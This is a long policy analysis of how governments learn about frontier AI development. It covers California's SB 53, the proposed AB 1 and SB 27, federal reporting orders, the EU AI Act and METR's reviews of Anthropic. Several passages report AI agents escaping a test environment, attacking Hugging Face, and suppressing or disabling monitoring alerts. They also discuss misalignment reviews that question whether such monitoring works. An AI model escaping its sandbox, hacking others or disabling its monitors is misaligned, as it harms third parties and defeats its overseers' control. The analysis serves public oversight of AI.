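
A state attorney general would be especially useful if a company and the White House were hiding a project together, because state attorneys general do not answer to the president. Two exceptions in the Act weaken this advantage. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal government activity, and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A secrecy clause in a federal contract might therefore release the company from its duty to report to California.

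### The Hugging Face attack

The first serious case arose in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

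OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found in September that the state had concluded SB 53 did not require a report. The law's definitions make this conclusion understandable. Two of the four kinds of reportable incident require a death or an injury, and nobody has reported either. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is deception of the developer, and whether the attack qualifies depends on what the agents did to avoid monitoring and how much that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that examined SB 53, is less certain than the state. Her page introducing a bill to strengthen the law, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and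 Enforcement Act* (2026), calls it "unclear" whether the attack met the threshold. Wiener, whose original draft was broader, blames the governor for preferring a narrower law.

A lower threshold would have solved only part of the problem. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI had not noticed that its agents were attacking another company. The victim was a technology company that could detect and trace the intrusion. If the agents had only misused OpenAI's own computers, there might have been no outsider to notice and report it.

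Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in November. He alleged that the company had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and had withheld the full list of incidents it knew about (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, California could not get a complete account in the weeks before it sued, even though it had legal powers over a company in its own territory and was investigating an attack the company had publicly admitted. Investigators asking about a model they only suspected existed would have much less to go on.

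OpenAI disputes that it hides its problems. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found. Bonta's case does draw on OpenAI's own disclosures. For example, the company reported in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks close to the fourth kind of incident in SB 53, but the developer is the first to judge whether its agents used deception and whether the catastrophic risk materially increased.

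Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. His office is still monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, but the state's main action so far over a frontier model's behaviour was formally brought under other laws.

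### "Trust but verify" and the other state laws

Defenders of SB 53 never expected it to be enough by itself. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long guide to implementing the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims. This arrangement is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Rules written too early might entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for certainty could leave society exposed to serious risks.

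This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but SB 53 does much more to establish trust than to verify what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports, but the Act gives it no power to enter a laboratory, question staff or test a model. Verification therefore falls mainly to the attorney general, usually after something has gone wrong. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs stronger outside evaluation, better reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

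Finding enough independent experts may be difficult. One of the guide's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide and earlier wrote the transparency proposals with Kokotajlo, has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that the state and the companies are recruiting from the same small group, though they do not show that anyone's judgement was biased.

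Officials also need to know which companies the law covers, and the developer is currently best placed to tell whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions and consider whether people other than the developer could verify which companies meet them. These reviews could lead to a new threshold as training methods change, but the department can only make recommendations to the Legislature.

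The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies the same main parts in New York's and Illinois's laws as in California's: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. New York's law differs from California's in two ways that matter for detection. First, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline helps the state respond, but it does not help developers notice incidents. Second, the law creates an office to assess large developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Specialists who compare several companies' filings may notice a suspiciously thin one sooner than a disaster agency would. Because all three states rely on frameworks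 and reports that developers write, a second or third filing adds little unless someone can compare it with independent evidence.

### AB 1 would put evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. The outside organisations formally sponsoring it include Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the attorney general's department is also a sponsor and that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author.

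The bill would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and 10,000 take 29 days. The bill would also define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would extend the definition to well-funded laboratories with no products, but the state would still need honest accounts to know how much they had spent.

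AB 1 would require the developer of the model used from March to August to assess the model's catastrophic risks before internal use began. The bill counts recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as such a risk. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside each large developer, so the company would no longer be the only source of information about the model. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also describes the bill as extending California's rules to model development.

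AB 1 would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include cases like the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. In the Hugging Face case, such an order could have come well before a lawsuit. Bauer-Kahan argues that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering what happened.

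Embedded evaluators can help only where the state has placed them, so a developer that had concealed its size or its training runs would have none. At a company that complied, someone would still have to decide which meetings and logs evaluators could access, who paid them and what happened when they disagreed with management. Khari Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory AI audits. Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems first.

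### SB 27 would limit the compute spent on AI research

Senator Josh Becker introduced a more ambitious bill on the same day. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide compute between safety research and advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, as White explains. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the deployment of frontier models and order companies to do more research into the models' risks.

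The bill would also cap the share of a company's compute used for AI research and development. Mowshowitz lists other controls: a minimum to spend on safety and security, a delay before a new model may work on AI research, and possibly limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance. The government would decide how these limits change over time. The delay resembles the one Amodei has proposed for federal law, but outside evaluators would provide evidence beyond the company's word that it had waited.

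A weakness of a proportional cap is that it would let a company do more research as it acquired more chips. Under a 25% limit, a company with 1.2 million H100e could use 300,000 of them for research, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days at 40% utilisation. If it then doubled its chips to serve more customers, it could double its research as well. A company with few customers would have much less room for research than an equally capable rival with a large business. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who supports other parts of the bill, is worried about proportional compute caps.

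Checking the cap would be as hard as checking the breakdown in the proposed spending reports, since a company could label its own research as work for customers. Evaluators could compare the labels with customer invoices, job logs and the researchers' own accounts if the company gave them complete records. SB 27 therefore depends more on reliable compute verification than SB 53, which does not require developers to report how they divide their chips.

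Becker's main reason for the bill is that competition keeps developers from slowing down on their own. He says people at AI companies have told him they are frightened of the present course. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, argued that companies skip basic safety practices because none can risk falling behind. A rule that binds all the leading developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, at least among those California can regulate. Several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have welcomed the bills, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supports both, but they were not speaking for their employers.

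There are also serious reasons for doubt. The American Enterprise Institute considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a stronger argument against fixed compute limits than against AB 1's incident reports. Even Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier for fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could begin improving itself within a year. Someone who expects that to take ten years has less reason to risk bad rules now.

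The federal government may also object. It has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, citing the danger of overregulation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Mowshowitz replies that waiting for Congress is no longer a credible alternative.

As of 8 December 2026, both bills had only been introduced, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Any bill that passes will go to Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, whom Adler has urged to make SB 27 a priority. SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium, will also be before legislators.

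## Reporting large training runs to governments in the United States and the European Union

SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the state that a large training run has begun. The federal government came close to imposing that duty in 2024, but a new president dropped the plan. The White House has since set up a system for examining models shortly before release, but it will not publish the rules. The European Union has a notification duty, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

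### The reports that Biden ordered

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models would report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in adversarial tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster would report its location and total capacity. Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the model reports covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The cluster reports covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second.

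At 16-bit precision, a cluster of that size has about 100,000 H100s, which take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. Having two thresholds gave the government a rough cross-check, since a company that didn't report such a model would also have needed the cluster's owner not to report the cluster. The check had a large gap, because a developer with 50,000 H100s could cross the model threshold in 58 days without using a reportable cluster.

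The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president gather information about the industries that national defence depends on. Under section 705, the government can issue subpoenas, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, although the maximum fine is only $10,000. Critics doubted that Congress had meant a 1950 law on defence production to cover commercial AI research. On paper, though, these investigative powers were much stronger than those SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services.

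The Commerce Department published a draft rule in September 2024. It would have required US companies to tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter whether they were training a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. A similar requirement would have applied to large computing clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

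The six-month forecast would have been particularly useful against secret development because it covered models that did not exist yet, whether or not the developer planned to release them. The developer in the SB 53 example, whose model never left the company, would have had to report the training run before it started. In January 2024, Commerce had also proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, which would have given the government a source of information besides the developer.

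Neither rule became final. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He could end the scheme without Congress because Biden had based it on an executive order and an old statute rather than a new law.

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The framework in Trump's June order is about testing models that developers are preparing to release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes it as closely mirroring Biden's requirement, but the resemblance is limited because Biden's reports would have covered training plans and computing clusters.

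Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can do three things:

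- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argues that to impose one lawfully, Trump would have needed authority from an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

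A dangerous model may take little compute to train, so a compute threshold can miss it. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that was excellent at AI research and unremarkable at hacking. The NSA also cannot test a model it doesn't know about, and Trump's order leaves it to the developer to make contact. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a company that plans no release has no deadline for offering access.

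### Export controls and the meaning of "voluntary"

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took much more forceful action. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter forbidding the company to give any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

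Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said they had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had found minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the ban covered foreigners from every country. Users who query the model also never receive its weights or source code. Commerce's earlier rules distinguished potential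 access to a technology from its release, and treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls. According to the essay, foreign laboratories' copying of models by distillation would be a weak justification for the ban, because the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as a release of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

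The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, before any ruling. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, and waited until July for permission to launch more widely.

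Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner strongly criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Events support the main conclusion, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight has good reason to agree to whatever the government asks.

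The letter also showed that export controls can restrict a model's use inside a company, since it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. SB 53 gives California no comparable power. But Commerce could write the letter only because Anthropic had already launched one of the models and told the government about both. A company with a secret model would be safe from such an order until somebody reported the model, and the events of June gave companies a new reason not to disclose their models.

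### Does telling the government end the secrecy?

The administration finished the framework around the end of July and decided not to publish it. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details, leaving other developers, researchers and allied governments without them. Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described some of the contents, citing people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government must limit which employees can use a model and log who does.

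Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what a product will let hackers do, but it also means the government would usually see a model only after months of internal use, the period that worries Kokotajlo most.

On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the executive branch now decides which models companies may release, when, and to whom, "almost entirely in secret". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a supporting declaration by Josh Becker, the California senator who later introduced SB 27. In September, the two sides reached an agreement about the documents, but according to The Information's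 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce the key ones.

*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a letter of 30 October in which the government lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withholds every page. The records are the seven-page framework, dated 31 July; a draft order from May that discusses legal authority; and 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says disclosure could gravely damage national security, and also claims exemptions for commercial secrets, cybersecurity information and presidential advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

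Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers train models to pass it, and might help attackers too. The advocacy groups that signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. The reports to Biden's administration would also have been mostly confidential, because the Defense Production Act protects business information. But his administration published the draft rule and invited comments, so anyone could read which companies would have to report and what questions they would have to answer. Under Trump's framework, the rules are secret too. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share a model with foreign governments.

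Reporting to a government that keeps the information to itself therefore lets some officials know but leaves most of the secrecy in place. The company no longer decides alone, and NSA testers may find a dangerous ability that its own staff missed, which helps with some of the risks from a model nobody fully understands. Reporting does much less to prevent the concentration of power. Kokotajlo already expected a secret project to tell the White House, and the framework would involve the executive branch but nobody able to check it. Conner gives the example of the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything of the kind, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it happened.

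Congress could give more people information about AI development without publishing anything sensitive. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. A president who wanted to hide a project would then have to keep the company's report from reaching the department, or break the law by not notifying Congress.

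### The EU's notification duty

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets out a public procedure for anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the Union.

1. *Presumption.* Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.
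2. *Notification.* Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the duty can arise before training ends. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines expect providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts.
3. *Rebuttal.* The provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite the compute used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status, and the provider can ask for a reassessment later.
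4. *Duties.* The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
5. *Publication.* The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The public list makes the European system more open than the American one, although most of what providers submit stays confidential. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model the panel considers dangerous, and ask the Commission to demand information from the provider.

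These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents and information from companies. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

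The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company must persuade a judge if it wants to delay an inspection of its model.

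The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would mainly delay the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and would not change the 10^25 threshold or the two-week notification duty.

Before its powers took effect, the European Commission had to negotiate for access to models. It confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, nearly two months after the company announced the model. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses such a request, at least if the model is on the EU market.

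### Models that stay inside the company

The Act probably does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Its duties fall on "providers", who place a model on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to Recital 97, in the preamble that guides interpretation, a company has not placed a model on the market if it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

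That wording is ambiguous. An internal model that screens job applicants would count because it affects people's rights. A model that runs the safety filters on a product for European customers might also count. An internal model that designs the next generation of models is harder to classify. The Commission could argue that the company's products depend on it, and the company could answer that customers never use it and that research is exempt. The courts would have to decide, and recitals do not bind them.

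The two-week deadline is still useful in the common case of a developer that intends to sell its model in Europe. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP, even if it plans to use the model privately for six months first. The Commission would then know about the model during those six months, while California might not. However, a developer that has not decided whether to release the model, or says it has not, can argue that it owes no notice yet.

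A developer that never intends to sell in Europe can ignore the EU AI Act, since the EU has no market access to withdraw. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exceptions cover a large part of what a covert government project would do.

### A threshold that depends on honesty

The limits of the threshold are easiest to see with numbers. A company that plans to sell its next model in Europe rents 20,000 H100s and trains for 60 days at 40% utilisation:

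20,000 chips × 5,184,000 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is four times the European threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. It is less than half of either California's threshold or Biden's, so neither would have applied. The company decides to say nothing.

The European Commission gets no automatic alert when the developer fails to report the training run. The chips draw about 26 megawatts, an unremarkable load for a commercial data centre. The cloud company knows who rented them, but the AI Act does not require it to report large customers. The Commission can demand documents from a provider, but it first needs some reason to suspect that provider. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models also give it no express power to search offices, a power its competition officials have. An employee could report the run through the confidential channel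 that the AI Office opened in November 2025. Otherwise, the Commission is likely to find out only when the model goes on sale and testers notice how good it is. The fine may then be large, but it comes after the period of secrecy that the notice was meant to reveal. To learn of the run earlier, the Commission would need information from sources other than the developer, such as reports from cloud companies or technical checks on the chips.

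Better algorithms weaken the threshold even if everyone is honest. Epoch AI has estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued and our company had trained its model in January 2027, an equally capable one would need steadily less:

| Date of training | Compute for the same capability | Time on 20,000 H100s | Above the EU threshold? |
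|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 60 days | Yes |
| September 2027 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 30 days | Yes |
| May 2028 | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 days | Barely |
| January 2029 | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 days | No |

By January 2029, a developer willing to wait 60 days could do the same training with 2,500 H100s, which draw a little over three megawatts. The estimate is uncertain because the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 14 months. The compute needed for the same capability would therefore fall below the threshold between ten and 29 months after the first run.

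Efficiency gains will not take the leading companies below the threshold, because they use those gains to train more capable models and keep increasing their compute as well. A fixed threshold will cover more and more of their ordinary products. It will increasingly miss models from smaller developers repeating what the leaders did a year or two earlier, and from anyone with a better, unpublished method. If the company in the example had secretly found a way to train five times as efficiently, it could have reached the same capability in January 2027 with 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in 12 days, without crossing the threshold.

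The drafters of the AI Act foresaw part of this problem and allowed the Commission to change the threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware, and to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models, and the Commission would have to keep lowering it. Designation is more precise, since officials can consider a model's test results, its training data and how many businesses use it. But an unreleased model has no business users, and its test results are on the company's servers.

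## METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic: what outsiders learned with inside access

Regulators seldom see the test results of unreleased models, but in 2026 a small group from METR, an outside evaluation organization, did. Anthropic let them study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, although no law required it to. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from the public version of the review.

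### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-written safety commitments, which include a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions in the July 2026 version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the extra speed must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. Outsiders would struggle to check either condition.

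In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys with poorly calibrated guesses.

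Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company disclosed that its AI model, Claude, wrote a "large majority" of the code its engineers merged into production. The public version of the report also said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could read a private version, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"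 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, but it mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2. Someone who saw only the public version would have placed the company below the threshold, while someone who saw the private version would have placed it roughly at the threshold. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably not help, since it does not cover fast research in itself and Anthropic could cite its own central estimate as evidence of good faith.

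### The October review of misalignment

METR first reviewed a different part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers had not intended. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

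METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

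Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. But reviewers who have only a company's own document can find weak arguments much more easily than incidents the company never wrote down.

Anthropic withheld at least one important incident from the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that Anthropic asked Claude to review the misalignment section and published the criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about model alignment when it could have published an abstracted account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but in this case its review revealed an omission that readers could not have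 found themselves.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

The study of AI-accelerated research went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

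METR saw a lot of information that no disclosure law currently requires companies to share. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that lists measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the compute Anthropic used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also had data on headcount and on how staff used AI.

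The published estimate rests mainly on benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI maintains a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale so that analysts can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR took the rate at which Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 and divided it by the earlier rate. If the best score had been rising by ten points a year and then rose by 19, the ratio would be 1.9, which is the figure METR obtained. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, combines this measurement with the internal evidence to reach a judgement of about two. The estimates vary considerably with the method:

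| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement for Anthropic, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same models under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

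The low end of the third row shows almost no change. The last row is also awkward, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Also, on any index of this kind, a doubled slope means doubled progress only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

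METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to tell whether the model has reached it. Benchmarks are made of such tasks, but research also includes less well-specified work, such as choosing a promising question. A model could therefore double its pace on the index without improving as fast at the parts of research that are hardest to score.

Even so, access to Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure the company had already published, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there had been one jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had hinted at more than that in its own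 documents, but many outsiders had not believed or noticed the hints.

METR also guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

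On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. It also thought the August report had understated the acceleration.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

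Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. At the top of the assessment, METR explains that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

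Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a breakdown of training compute by domain would help a competitor allocate its own, and a forecast of the next model would help it set targets. Anyone who worries about a race between developers has reason to hesitate before demanding that the leading one publish its methods. The right to redact probably also made the access possible, since few companies would open their records to people who could publish anything they found. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

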